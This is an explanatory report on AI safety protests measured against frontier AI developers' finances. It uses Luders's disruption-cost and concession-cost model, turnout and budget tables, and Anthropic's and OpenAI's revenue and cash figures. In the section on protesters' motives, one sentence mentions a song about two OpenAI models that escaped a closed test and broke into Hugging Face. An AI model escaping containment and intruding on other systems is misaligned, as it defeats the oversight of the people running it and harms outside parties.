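# AI Safety Protests Compared with the Resources of Frontier AI Developers

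## How disruption costs and concession costs explain when firms give way

AI safety protests are marches, sit-ins, walkouts and other public actions by people who believe that companies are building powerful artificial intelligence faster than anyone can make it safe. The protesters want the companies to slow down or stop, and many think human extinction is a real possibility if they don't. Their main targets are the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. In a fundraising document, PauseAI US (2024) also names Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia among the companies it holds responsible.

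The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to Wikipedia's *PauseAI*. PauseAI describes itself as a community of volunteers and local groups coordinated by a nonprofit. It tries to persuade governments to pause the development of superhuman AI. Its American counterpart, PauseAI US, wants a pause on frontier development "until it is safe to proceed".

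Stop AI (also written StopAI), an Oakland group formed in 2024, goes further in aim and method. It wants governments to permanently ban artificial general intelligence, by which it means AI smarter than people. According to Wikipedia's *Stop AI*, police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) contrasts this civil disobedience with the older approach of AI safety advocates, who worked with laboratories and think tanks from the inside and worried about being taken seriously.

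By autumn 2026, organizations with quite different main concerns had joined in. The group Irreplaceable organized a walkout for October 20, 2026, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer advocates Public Citizen, the union National Nurses United and another AI protest group, Stop the AI Race.

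All of these groups want something that would cost the developers money. A study of lunch counters and department stores is the most useful source on whether protest can make a company accept such a cost.

### Luders's account of business and civil rights

The political scientist Joseph Luders developed his theory from the American civil rights movement, in a 2006 article in the *American Journal of Sociology* and then in a 2010 book, *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the causes of success in the movements themselves or their outside support. In the book's opening chapter, *The Logic of Social Movement Outcomes*, Luders (2010) judges their findings often contradictory or inconclusive, and starts by asking why a movement's targets give in.

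His answer rests on two costs. Disruption cost is what a movement's continued action costs a firm, such as lost sales, lost work, delay or added security. Concession cost is what the firm would lose by granting the movement's demand. A segregated restaurant bore a disruption cost when sit-ins kept diners away, and it faced a concession cost if white customers would leave once it served Black ones. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews, 2015) concludes that a movement has to make the costs of disruption outweigh the costs of concession, so a firm tends to concede when it expects disruption to cost it more.

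Luders sorts targets into four kinds by whether their disruption costs and concession costs are high or low. The version below follows Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?*, which adapted it from Luders's 2010 book.

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: gives the movement what it wants | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

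Accommodators give way because their disruption costs clearly exceed their concession costs, and resisters hold out because the reverse is true. Conformers have little at stake either way, so they do what their neighbors do. Vacillators stand to lose heavily whether they concede or resist, and Luders expects them to put off the choice with half-measures.

The Woolworth's store in Greensboro, North Carolina, integrated its lunch counter months after a sit-in began. On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at the whites-only counter, and the managers refused to serve them, assuming they would get tired and leave. The protest continued, and by July the store had lost about $200,000 in sales (the lost profit would have been smaller) and the company had cut the manager's pay, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Alston's *Greensboro Sit-Ins at Woolworth's, February-July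 1960* adds that the regional office had ordered integration by April but let the manager choose the date, and that he moved sooner because the counter in nearby Winston-Salem had already integrated. That example probably made conceding look less dangerous. The store served Black customers at the counter on July 25.

One store is weak evidence, but Biggs and Andrews found a similar pattern across 334 Southern cities. Sit-ins made a city's lunch counters much more likely to desegregate. Desegregation was also more likely where opposition was weak and where the movement's supporters had economic leverage, which is roughly what one would expect from Luders's two costs.

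Skeptics reply that most protest is too rare and too weak to impose costs that matter. Biggs and Andrews themselves noted that research on companies had shown that protest can inflict costs on a firm, but not whether those costs are enough to win real concessions. Answering that requires estimates of both the cost of disruption and the cost of concession.

### The rule as an inequality

A simple version of the rule that includes probabilities must cover a stated period, here one year. Let *D* be the disruption cost of a full year of protest, and *C* the concession cost over the same year. Let *p* be the probability that protest continues if the firm refuses, and *q* the probability that conceding ends a protest that would otherwise have continued.

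A firm that refuses expects to lose *pD*. A firm that concedes loses *C* for certain, and it still expects to lose (1 − *q*)*pD*, because the protesters may take the concession and stay. Conceding is cheaper when

*C* + (1 − *q*)*pD* < *pD*

which simplifies to

*pqD* > *C*.

The Greensboro managers began with a low estimate of *p*, and five months of protest corrected it.

Suppose that pickets outside a furniture chain would cost it $10 million over a year in lost profit and extra guards. The managers think the pickets have a 60 percent chance of lasting the year, and that giving in has a 50 percent chance of ending them. The expected saving from conceding, *pqD*, is 0.6 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $3 million. The chain would therefore gain by agreeing if the protesters wanted an outside audit of its timber suppliers that cost $1 million, but it would refuse if they wanted it to give up tropical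 hardwood at a cost of $40 million in profit.

At the same probabilities, the disruption cost would have to reach about $133 million, some 13 times its present size, before the managers were indifferent between conceding and holding out. The factor by which disruption cost would have to grow to equal concession cost is called the break-even multiple. It depends a good deal on the probabilities, and would be only 4 if the managers were sure that the pickets would last and that conceding would end them.

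If every furniture maker gave up hardwood at the same time, customers could not buy it elsewhere. Most of them would settle for oak, and the chain would lose perhaps $6 million instead of $40 million. The concession cost would fall from 13 times the disruption cost to 2 times, even though the pickets had not changed.

A cheap concession may still not be worth making if it is unlikely to end the protest. People who want hardwood gone may keep protesting after an audit. If *q* for the audit is only 10 percent, the expected saving falls to $600,000, which is less than the audit's $1 million cost.

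The choice of period can also mislead. A day's blockade does most of its harm that day, whereas a company that delays a product may lose customers for years afterward, so counting only one quarter could understate the cost of the delay. A fair comparison includes the later losses and the harm from protest over the same period, with a value of *p* that allows for protesters becoming discouraged.

### What protesters ask of AI developers

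AI protest has no single concession cost. In the chapter *Patterns of Regional Change*, Luders observes that a movement contains many bundles of demands and tactics, each with its own combination of disruption and concession costs. In *Local Struggles* (2010), Luders describes targets working out their costs from their own exposure and from what they expect third parties to do. For a frontier developer, the third parties include customers, investors, governments and, above all, rival developers.

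One of the milder concessions a developer could make is to publish a safety commitment that states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Writing the document takes some staff time, but the main cost comes later if the commitment is binding, because the company may have to hold back a model while a rival sells one. A vague commitment avoids that cost because it doesn't force the company to hold anything back, but for the same reason it is unlikely to satisfy anyone outside the company.

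Letting outside evaluators test models, preferably before release, has a higher concession cost. The developer has to give up engineers' time, reveal something about unreleased products, and risk a delay or an embarrassing result. These costs recur with each new model, but they leave the business intact and would shrink if rivals admitted evaluators on the same terms. The problem is again *q*, since an evaluation program is unlikely to end a sit-in by people who want the technology banned.

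A developer that supports a conditional pause says publicly that it would halt if the other leading developers did the same. This costs almost nothing on the day of the announcement, but its expected cost is the probability that the others agree multiplied by the cost of pausing alongside them, plus any damage the statement does to investors' and recruits' confidence. Signing is therefore a much more serious commitment for an executive who thinks a treaty is near than for one who is certain that rivals will never agree.

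Other campaigners base the condition on safety instead of on what rivals do. In a national poll that accompanied the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, 64 percent of Americans said that no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so the poll does not come from a neutral party. A company that endorsed this condition could wait a long time, and the cost to the company would depend heavily on whether its rivals had to wait too.

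A unilateral slowdown, in which one developer slows its capability work while its rivals continue, is a much larger demand. Customers can move to a better model elsewhere, and researchers and investors can follow them. The developer must still meet its compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing capacity. PauseAI, the movement's largest group, says in its *Theory of Change* that pausing is costly because the first company to develop a new AI can make a lot of money, and it does not expect any single company or country to pause. It instead seeks a treaty to bring about a coordinated slowdown, in which all leading developers slow together by agreement, law or treaty, much like the furniture makers' joint retreat from hardwood. Biggs and Andrews found that Southern store managers in 1960 were likewise reluctant to desegregate alone, and that it usually took a formal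 committee to get several businesses to move together.

The last demand, made by Stop AI, is to shut down every project working toward artificial general intelligence, including OpenAI's. For a company that does little besides AI, the concession cost is close to the whole value of the company. Protest cannot cost the owners more than that, and *p* and *q* cannot exceed 1. So *pqD* can at most equal *C*, and managers who follow the rule would have no financial reason to agree, however large the protest became. Google is a partial exception because protest could in principle also hurt its search and advertising business, and those losses might exceed the value of its AI work. For OpenAI or Anthropic, closure would have to come from a government or from people willing to disregard the financial cost.

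The theory has two limits. Managers do not always weigh disruption and concession costs, and many protesters are not trying to raise a company's costs. Turner and De Fazio applied Luders's model to Northern Ireland in 1968 and found that it fitted most of the cabinet but not William Craig, the home affairs minister, who kept resisting the civil rights movement even when doing so lost him his post. Managers who do weigh the costs can misjudge them. Wright, in *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, shows that desegregation was very good for Southern business, although most businesses there had resisted it because they believed segregation was profitable. Protesters often have aims beyond the company. The October 2026 rally covered in KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) took place at a company's door but also called on Congress to regulate.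 A Stop AI organizer, in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), hoped both to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and to raise public attention. Fishman and Everson (2016) count talking with power-holders and displacing them as routes to success alongside disruption. Even the civil rights protests had much of their effect indirectly. Most of them targeted local businesses, yet Andrews and Gaby (2015), in *Local Protest and Federal Policy*, locate their influence in national politics, where President Kennedy decided in 1963 to pursue major civil rights legislation.

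## How many people and how much money the protest groups have mobilized

The largest protest devoted to AI risk so far drew about 300 people in London, and PauseAI and PauseAI US together run on roughly half a million dollars a year. Both figures are uncertain because counts of the same crowd can differ by a factor of two or more and the groups' accounts have gaps. Crowds and budgets are evidence of how much trouble a movement can cause (*D*) and whether it will last (*p*), both of which a company has to guess when deciding whether to give way.

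### Turnout since 2023

The early protests were frequent and tiny. PauseAI held its first outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels (Fortune, 2026), and it lists 14 protests between May and November 2023, without attendance figures. Six took place in London, and the last was at Bletchley Park, the site of the first AI Safety Summit. In 2024 the protests spread further but stayed small. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* reported protests in thirteen countries, but by the spring of 2025 no PauseAI UK protest had reached 50 people. That June, about 60 people demonstrated outside Google DeepMind in London over the company's safety commitments for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

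Stop AI has relied on a few people willing to risk arrest. Turnout is a poor measure of this kind of protest because three people can block a door. Before the demonstration described in FOX LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, the group promised that at least six people would sit down in front of OpenAI's doors. Police arrested three protesters for trespassing. A jury has also convicted one protester, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and related offenses at OpenAI's headquarters, according to the San Francisco District Attorney.

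The London march of February 28, 2026 went from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google. In a press release that day, PauseAI (2026) said that more than 300 people had marched. A later PauseAI page gives a figure of around 500, while MIT Technology Review reported a couple of hundred. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* explains part of the gap. It gives an estimate of 300 at the peak and attributes the figure of 500 to the co-organizer, Pull the Plug, which counted everyone who came during the day, including to a discussion assembly after the march. Even the peak is uncertain, because people came and went and nobody could see the whole crowd at once. The day's total is a better guide to how many people the organizers can reach than the peak, which better reflects how much of a street the crowd can fill.

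Crowd counts in San Francisco differ just as much. On March 3, the QuitGPT movement, which urges people to stop using ChatGPT, protested at OpenAI's headquarters over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Futurism's *Against the Machine* counted about 50 people, and Hunter (2026), in *SF OpenAI Pentagon Protest 01*, counted about 100. On March 21, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported that "dozens" gathered at the start, while Dada (2026), in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, reported nearly 200 people. More people may have joined along the route, or the two reports may reflect different guesses.

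Accounts agree more closely on the turnout on July 11, when Stop the AI Race led a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives no number beyond the "hundreds" in its title. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), written by a marcher, puts the crowd in the low hundreds.

The late summer protests were smaller, but there were more of them. On August 10, more than 30 students occupied the Washington, D.C., building that houses OpenAI's new lobbying office, and police arrested 13, according to Common Dreams (2026). GeekWire reports that a protest in Bellevue, Washington, that week was part of a series called "Dump Big Tech", with actions in more than 20 states during August. On September 17, about two dozen people protested outside the Dreamforce software conference in San Francisco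 (Torrez, 2026).

Irreplaceable's walkout on October 20 reached about 50 American cities and college campuses, more places than any other single day of AI protest in the table below. KQED found only about two dozen protesters at OpenAI's San Francisco office. That site had an obvious target and plenty of local activists, so the number of locations should not be taken as evidence of a mass turnout. But it is only one site, and turnout may have been higher on campuses, where students may find it easier to leave a lecture than workers do to travel to a protest on a Tuesday.

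L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* announced a November 14 march from the American embassy to the Chinese embassy and on to the Trocadéro. Marches were also planned that day in San Francisco, New York and Washington. The Paris organizers wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to agree to stop the AI arms race when they met in China later that month.

In the table, a dash means that the source gives no figure.

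| Date | Place | Organizer | Turnout | Source | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–Nov 2023 | 14 protests, mostly in Europe and the US | PauseAI (12), others (2) | — | PauseAI | — |
| 2024 | Thirteen countries | PauseAI | — | TIME | — |
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen | Transformer | — |
| Feb 28, 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | More than 300; or 300 at peak, 500 over the day | PauseAI; Transformer | — |
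| Mar 3, 2026 | San Francisco | QuitGPT | About 50; about 100 | Futurism; Hunter | — |
| Mar 21, 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens; nearly 200 | Campbell; Dada | — |
| July 11, 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Hundreds; low hundreds | Hunter; Sloan | — |
| Aug 10, 2026 | Washington, DC | Student activists | More than 30 | Common Dreams | 13 |
| Aug 2026 | More than 20 US states | "Dump Big Tech" | — | GeekWire | — |
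| Sept 17, 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 24 | Torrez | — |
| Oct 20, 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About 24 at OpenAI | KQED | — |
| Nov 14, 2026 | Paris, San Francisco, New York, Washington | Stop the AI Race and Pause IA, with others, in Paris | — (advance notice) | L'Agenda Militant Indépendant | — |

### Growth of the largest protest

PauseAI UK has described its protests as doubling in size about every seven months. Attendance rose faster than that between June 2025 and February 2026, from about 60 people to 300, doubling about every 3.4 months. But the February march in London was held jointly with Pull the Plug, and PauseAI UK thinks each group supplied half the marchers. Counting only PauseAI's 150, attendance doubled about every six months, which is close to the group's own figure.

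Two protests are weak evidence of a trend. Turnout also depends on how hard the organizers work. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, says a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he had been busy with other things.

The later events of 2026 don't fit the trend well. Starting from 300 in late February, a seven-month doubling time implies a largest protest of about 460 by July 11 and about 700 by November 14. The July march drew "low hundreds", and none of the later counts in the table clearly exceeds London's. Turnout in San Francisco and London isn't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that growth has stopped. The number of places and organizations taking part clearly grew after February. A company with one headquarters might reasonably worry more about a crowd of 1,000 at its door than about 50 crowds of 20 around the country, although a member of Congress could worry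 more about the smaller crowds.

### Income, staff and volunteers

PauseAI Global, the international body, is a small charity. PauseAI's *Legal Information* describes it as a Dutch foundation established in February 2024, with an unpaid board of three. The organization says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year, on work in more than 15 countries. In 2026 it appealed for donations because it expected to run out of money in October.

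Part of the work depends on very small payments to volunteers. PauseAI set out to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month each throughout 2026. It says this stipend can turn someone with a few spare hours on weekends into a chapter leader.

PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership and a budget about as large as PauseAI Global's. Its 2024 tax filing, as summarized by Lucido Data, shows revenue of $288,000, expenses of $249,000 and five unpaid officers and board members, though the group also has a director of operations on staff. In a later fundraising update, PauseAI US said that a $100,000 appeal had covered more than a third of its 2025 runway, which implies a budget somewhat under $300,000. With PauseAI Global's $200,000, the two groups' combined budget is about half a million dollars a year.

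PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI Global has been paying for it, so adding that amount to the total would count it twice. The British group has a director, a deputy director and about 20 volunteers who each do more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month. Perhaps 100 supporters turn up more or less reliably when asked.

That last number is more useful than the membership figures, because joining an online community takes only a minute. PauseAI at one stage reported that more than 1,000 people had joined it, and it now speaks of thousands of supporters and volunteers. If a hundred people can be relied on in Britain, where PauseAI has held its largest protests, the dependable core worldwide is probably in the hundreds.

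Much less information is available about Stop AI. In the summer of 2025 it advertised a weekly bar meeting in San Francisco and another in Berkeley, which suggests a local group of dozens at most. Its income and staff are unclear.

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026, according to KQED. Its walkout partners have members, mailing lists and experienced organizers that PauseAI lacks. The half-million-dollar figure excludes those resources, so it understates what the wider coalition could spend if AI became a priority for it. A partner's name on the walkout page is weak evidence that AI is a priority for that partner. Two dozen people came to OpenAI's door, so most of the partners' members probably did not take part.

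### What brought people to the protests

Only some of these people came because they fear extinction. In London, PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, but Transformer also met picture-book authors and illustrators angry that AI companies had taken their work, and found that data centers and their water use were among the most common concerns. Pull the Plug focuses on harms from current AI products and wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Frieda Lurken, one of its two founders, also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. PauseAI estimated that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers of supporters at the march, but at least one marcher thought Pull the Plug's outnumbered PauseAI's by three to one.

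Protesters on March 3 focused mainly on war and surveillance. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports chants against a "robot war" and a surveillance state, and Futurism also reports complaints about jobs and the environment. Three days earlier in London, the marchers Transformer asked about the Pentagon dispute hadn't been following it.

The students in Washington talked about whether they would have jobs after college and clean drinking water. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) listed jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety as the expected topics of the October walkout. Signs outside OpenAI that day read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

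Stop the AI Race draws a crowd more like PauseAI's. It asks the chief executive of each leading lab to commit publicly to a conditional pause. Sloan joined the July march because of that demand and would have stayed away from a general protest against AI. Yet he thinks a pause is worthwhile even if the danger is less than existential, so people can support a pause without expecting extinction.

A single protest can also fit more than one category. The Bellevue demonstrators belonged to a campaign largely about data centers, but they performed a song about two OpenAI models that had escaped a closed test in July and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

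A crowd with mixed grievances lowers *q*, the chance that any one concession by a company ends the protest. A pause in frontier development would give PauseAI much of what it wants, but it would do nothing for an illustrator whose pictures are already in the training data and little for a town that objects to an existing data center. The mixture could also make protest last longer, because people who suffer a setback on one issue still have other reasons to march.

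### Participant-hours in 2026

A march of 300 people and an occupation by 30 can be compared by multiplying the number of people by the hours each spent. The Paris march was scheduled to last two hours. London's lasted longer, counting the assembly, and most people also have to travel. The estimate below uses three hours per person throughout.

Where counts conflict, the estimate uses a figure between them, except in London, where it uses the peak. It assumes 50 people at each location of the October walkout, which is twice the number at OpenAI, and 50 in each of 20 states for "Dump Big Tech". For each November march it assumes 150 people, the same figure it uses for March 21.

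The last column is a guess at how many people came mainly because of extreme risks from advanced AI. It counts half of the London marchers, everyone at the pause and treaty protests, and a tenth of the people in the two broad national campaigns. It counts nobody from the March 3 protest or the Washington occupation, which makes the total too low, but probably by only a few people.

| Event in 2026 | People | Hours | People there mainly for extreme risk |
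|---|---:|---:|---:|
| London, Feb 28 | 300 | 900 | 150 |
| San Francisco, Mar 3 | 75 | 225 | 0 |
| San Francisco, Mar 21 | 150 | 450 | 150 |
| San Francisco, July 11 | 300 | 900 | 300 |
| Washington, Aug 10 | 30 | 90 | 0 |
| "Dump Big Tech", Aug (20 × 50) | 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| San Francisco, Sept 17 | 24 | 72 | 24 |
| Walkout, Oct 20 (50 × 50) | 2,500 | 7,500 | 250 |
| Four marches, Nov 14 (4 × 150) | 600 | 1,800 | 600 |
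| **Total** | **4,979** | **14,937** | **1,574** |

The total is about 5,000 attendances and 15,000 hours. Some people went to several protests, so the number of individuals is lower. The hours equal a year's work for seven or eight full-time employees, at 2,000 hours each. Preparation adds more hours. PauseAI UK's 20 core volunteers, at three hours a month each, spend at least 720 hours a year, nearly as many as the 900 hours all participants spent on the London march.

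More than four-fifths of the attendances come from August's state actions, October's walkout and November's marches, for which the attendance is almost entirely assumed. A low estimate uses the smallest reported counts and assumes 25 people at each place in the two national campaigns, 50 at each November march, and two hours per person. That gives about 2,500 attendances and 5,000 hours. A high estimate uses the largest reported counts (reading "hundreds" as 400) and assumes 100 people at each place, 300 at each November march, and four hours per person. That gives about 9,500 attendances and 38,000 hours. These estimates leave out small local protests that drew no coverage and disputes over individual data centers.

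Counting only people who came mainly out of concern about extreme risk reduces the central estimate to about 1,600 attendances and 4,700 hours, a little under a third of the total. This assumes that a tenth of the participants in the October walkout came mainly for that reason. If half did, the figure would rise to about 7,700 hours. Accepting the three-to-one guess about London would remove only 225 hours.

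The balance reverses without the three sets of protests whose attendance is assumed. About 880 people attended the other six events, where someone counted the crowd, and on the same assumptions about 620 of them (seven in ten) came mainly out of concern about extreme risk. But the movement's claim to a national following in the United States rests largely on people who came for other reasons, to protests whose attendance is mostly a guess.

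## The revenue, capital and growth of the frontier developers

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day. At that rate, it takes in as much every four minutes as PauseAI and PauseAI US together spend in a year. OpenAI takes in the same amount in between six and seven minutes.

Revenue shows how much money a company would lose if its sales stopped, and cash shows how long it could endure the loss. As a company grows, the same dollar loss becomes a smaller share of its revenue. A protest that cost Anthropic 1 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 would have cost it less than 0.1 percent a year later.

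The figures for Anthropic are the most reliable, because the law required it to publish a prospectus, an account of its finances, before it sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who know what it told investors. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger companies, so the table gives figures for their owners. A dash marks a figure that is unavailable or wouldn't be comparable.

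| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | SpaceX (xAI) | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $17.0 billion (Q3 2026) | $10 billion (Q3 2026) | $101 billion (2025 average) | — | $50 billion (2025 average) |
| Run rate | $81 billion (October) | About $50 billion (September) | — | — | — |
| Revenue growth | 47% in a quarter | Nearly 50% in a quarter | 15% in a year | — | 22% in a year |
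| Cash | About $131 billion before the share sale | — | $127 billion (end of 2025) | — | $82 billion (end of 2025) |
| Recent funding | $119.5 billion (November) | $11 billion, the first part of a round | — | About $86 billion (June) | — |
| Market value | $1.75 trillion at first close | $1.25 trillion in the current round | — | About $1.95 trillion (November) | — |
| Compute | $901 billion committed | About $1.4 trillion over eight years (2025 statement) | $91 billion of capital spending in 2025 | — | $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 |

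### Revenue per day and per hour

Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $16,956 million in its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Over 92 days, that averages $184 million a day, or $7.7 million an hour. OpenAI's $10 billion averages $109 million a day.

Both companies were earning more than that by the end of the quarter. In early November, Anthropic disclosed run-rate revenue of about $81 billion as of October 31 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026). The last column below uses the half-million-dollar combined budget of PauseAI and PauseAI US.

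| | Revenue per day | Revenue per hour | Time to take in $500,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, third-quarter average | $184 million | $7.7 million | 3.9 minutes |
| Anthropic, October run rate | $222 million | $9.2 million | 3.2 minutes |
| OpenAI, third-quarter average | $109 million | $4.5 million | 6.6 minutes |
| OpenAI, September run rate | $137 million | $5.7 million | 5.3 minutes |

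Run rates can mislead because multiplying one month's revenue by twelve also multiplies any error or unusual sale in that month. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI later gave investors a figure for the end of that month that was about $20 billion lower. The two figures may use different definitions, but using the first would overstate the company's daily revenue by about 40%.

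The two developers also count sales differently. Anthropic includes everything that customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the partners kept a fifth of that revenue (an assumption for illustration), Anthropic's quarterly revenue would fall to about $15.3 billion under a method similar to OpenAI's. The partners would have to keep more than four-fifths to bring it down to OpenAI's $10 billion, so Anthropic very probably had higher revenue that quarter under any reasonable method.

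A complete halt in sales would cost a developer at most an hour's revenue for each hour it lasted. The actual loss would be smaller, because most monthly subscribers would keep paying through a short interruption and some business customers would run their jobs later. A crowd outside an office also doesn't stop the computers that serve customers.

Disruption cost depends on lost profit. A lunch counter without customers spends less on food, but an AI developer still has to pay for the computers it has contracted for, so most of the revenue it lost would also be lost profit. It could recover part of the value by using the idle computers for research, which would not please the protesters who had stopped its sales.

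The gap in labor is nearly as large. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September. The central estimate of 15,000 participant-hours for all AI protests in 2026 equals less than three hours of work by that staff.

### Why Anthropic's first-half loss was mostly an accounting charge

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026. Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of the loss was an accounting charge for the increased value of convertible notes. The total loss therefore makes the company look closer to failure, and more vulnerable to a modest protest, than it was.

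A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 on a note that converts into ten shares, when each share is worth $10. If the price rises to $50, the shares behind the note are worth $500, and the company may have to record the $400 increase as a loss. This loss doesn't reduce the company's cash, but the other shareholders are worse off because they will own a smaller part of the company after the conversion.

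Anthropic's reported loss was enormous because investors had come to value the company so highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, treats the notes as already converted and calls Anthropic profitable. Calling it profitable is a little generous, because Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. That was down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, however, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

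In the third quarter, Anthropic's net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes, and its operating loss was $567 million. The company attributed the operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity bought on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and to $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

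OpenAI's losses are much more serious. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, when it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The loss comes from running the business rather than from convertible notes.

### Cash, funding and how long a developer could hold out

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it before its share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher figure of $146.6 billion, which includes a credit line that Anthropic hadn't used.

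Anthropic's initial offering of 980 million shares at $83 each came to $81.3 billion, of which the company received $78.8 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX’s Gross Proceeds* (2026). Existing shareholders received $1.95 billion. Seven companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private placement.

The headline figure of $81.3 billion is now too low, because the number of shares sold had risen to 1.127 billion by the time the offering closed. The banks running the sale had evidently used their option to take 15 percent more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the offering and the private placement together raised about $119.5 billion. Anthropic's part of that plus its earlier cash comes to nearly $250 billion, before subtracting what it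 has spent since.

That would cover the company's operating expenses for about three and a half years with no revenue, at the third-quarter rate of $17.5 billion. But those expenses are rising fast, from $10.6 billion a quarter earlier, and the company has signed contracts for much more spending.

Those compute commitments stood at $900.9 billion by November 10, up from about $895 billion a week earlier. Of the $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz estimated the total at roughly $800 billion in October, when the prospectus gave no overall number, so the gap between his estimate and the later totals isn't evidence that Anthropic signed $100 billion of contracts in two weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments outside the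 stated total.

ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that only $70 billion of the bill for contracted compute is due in the next 12 months. After that, the bills average about $120 billion a year through 2030. Without revenue or new funding, $250 billion would pay for the contracted compute for about two and a half years, or less once salaries and other costs are counted.

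No protest has come close to stopping all of a developer's sales, so Anthropic is unlikely to run out of money under a blockade. Failing to grow is a more realistic risk. The payments due by 2030 average more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds the company's October run rate. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, judged that Anthropic had ample cash for now but would probably use it up quickly if it couldn't raise more. The company would therefore find it harder to ignore doubts about its growth from customers or investors than a bad month.

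OpenAI depends even more heavily on investors. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off a public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The $11 billion it has raised so far in this round would cover about one more quarter of losses at the third-quarter level. It also has money from earlier rounds, but its cash balance is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many quarters it could last.

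OpenAI's compute commitments are also hard to determine. In November 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. These figures cover different periods and probably mix firm contracts with plans, so they are weaker evidence than the totals in Anthropic's prospectus.

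Market value is the relevant figure for a demand like Stop AI's that a company close, because it is what the owners could lose, but it is very unstable. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion shortly before noon and about $1.75 trillion at the close, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That drop of some $260 billion was more than three times the company's annual run rate. OpenAI's valuation looks steadier only because investors negotiate it every few months, while Anthropic's shares trade all day.

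### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

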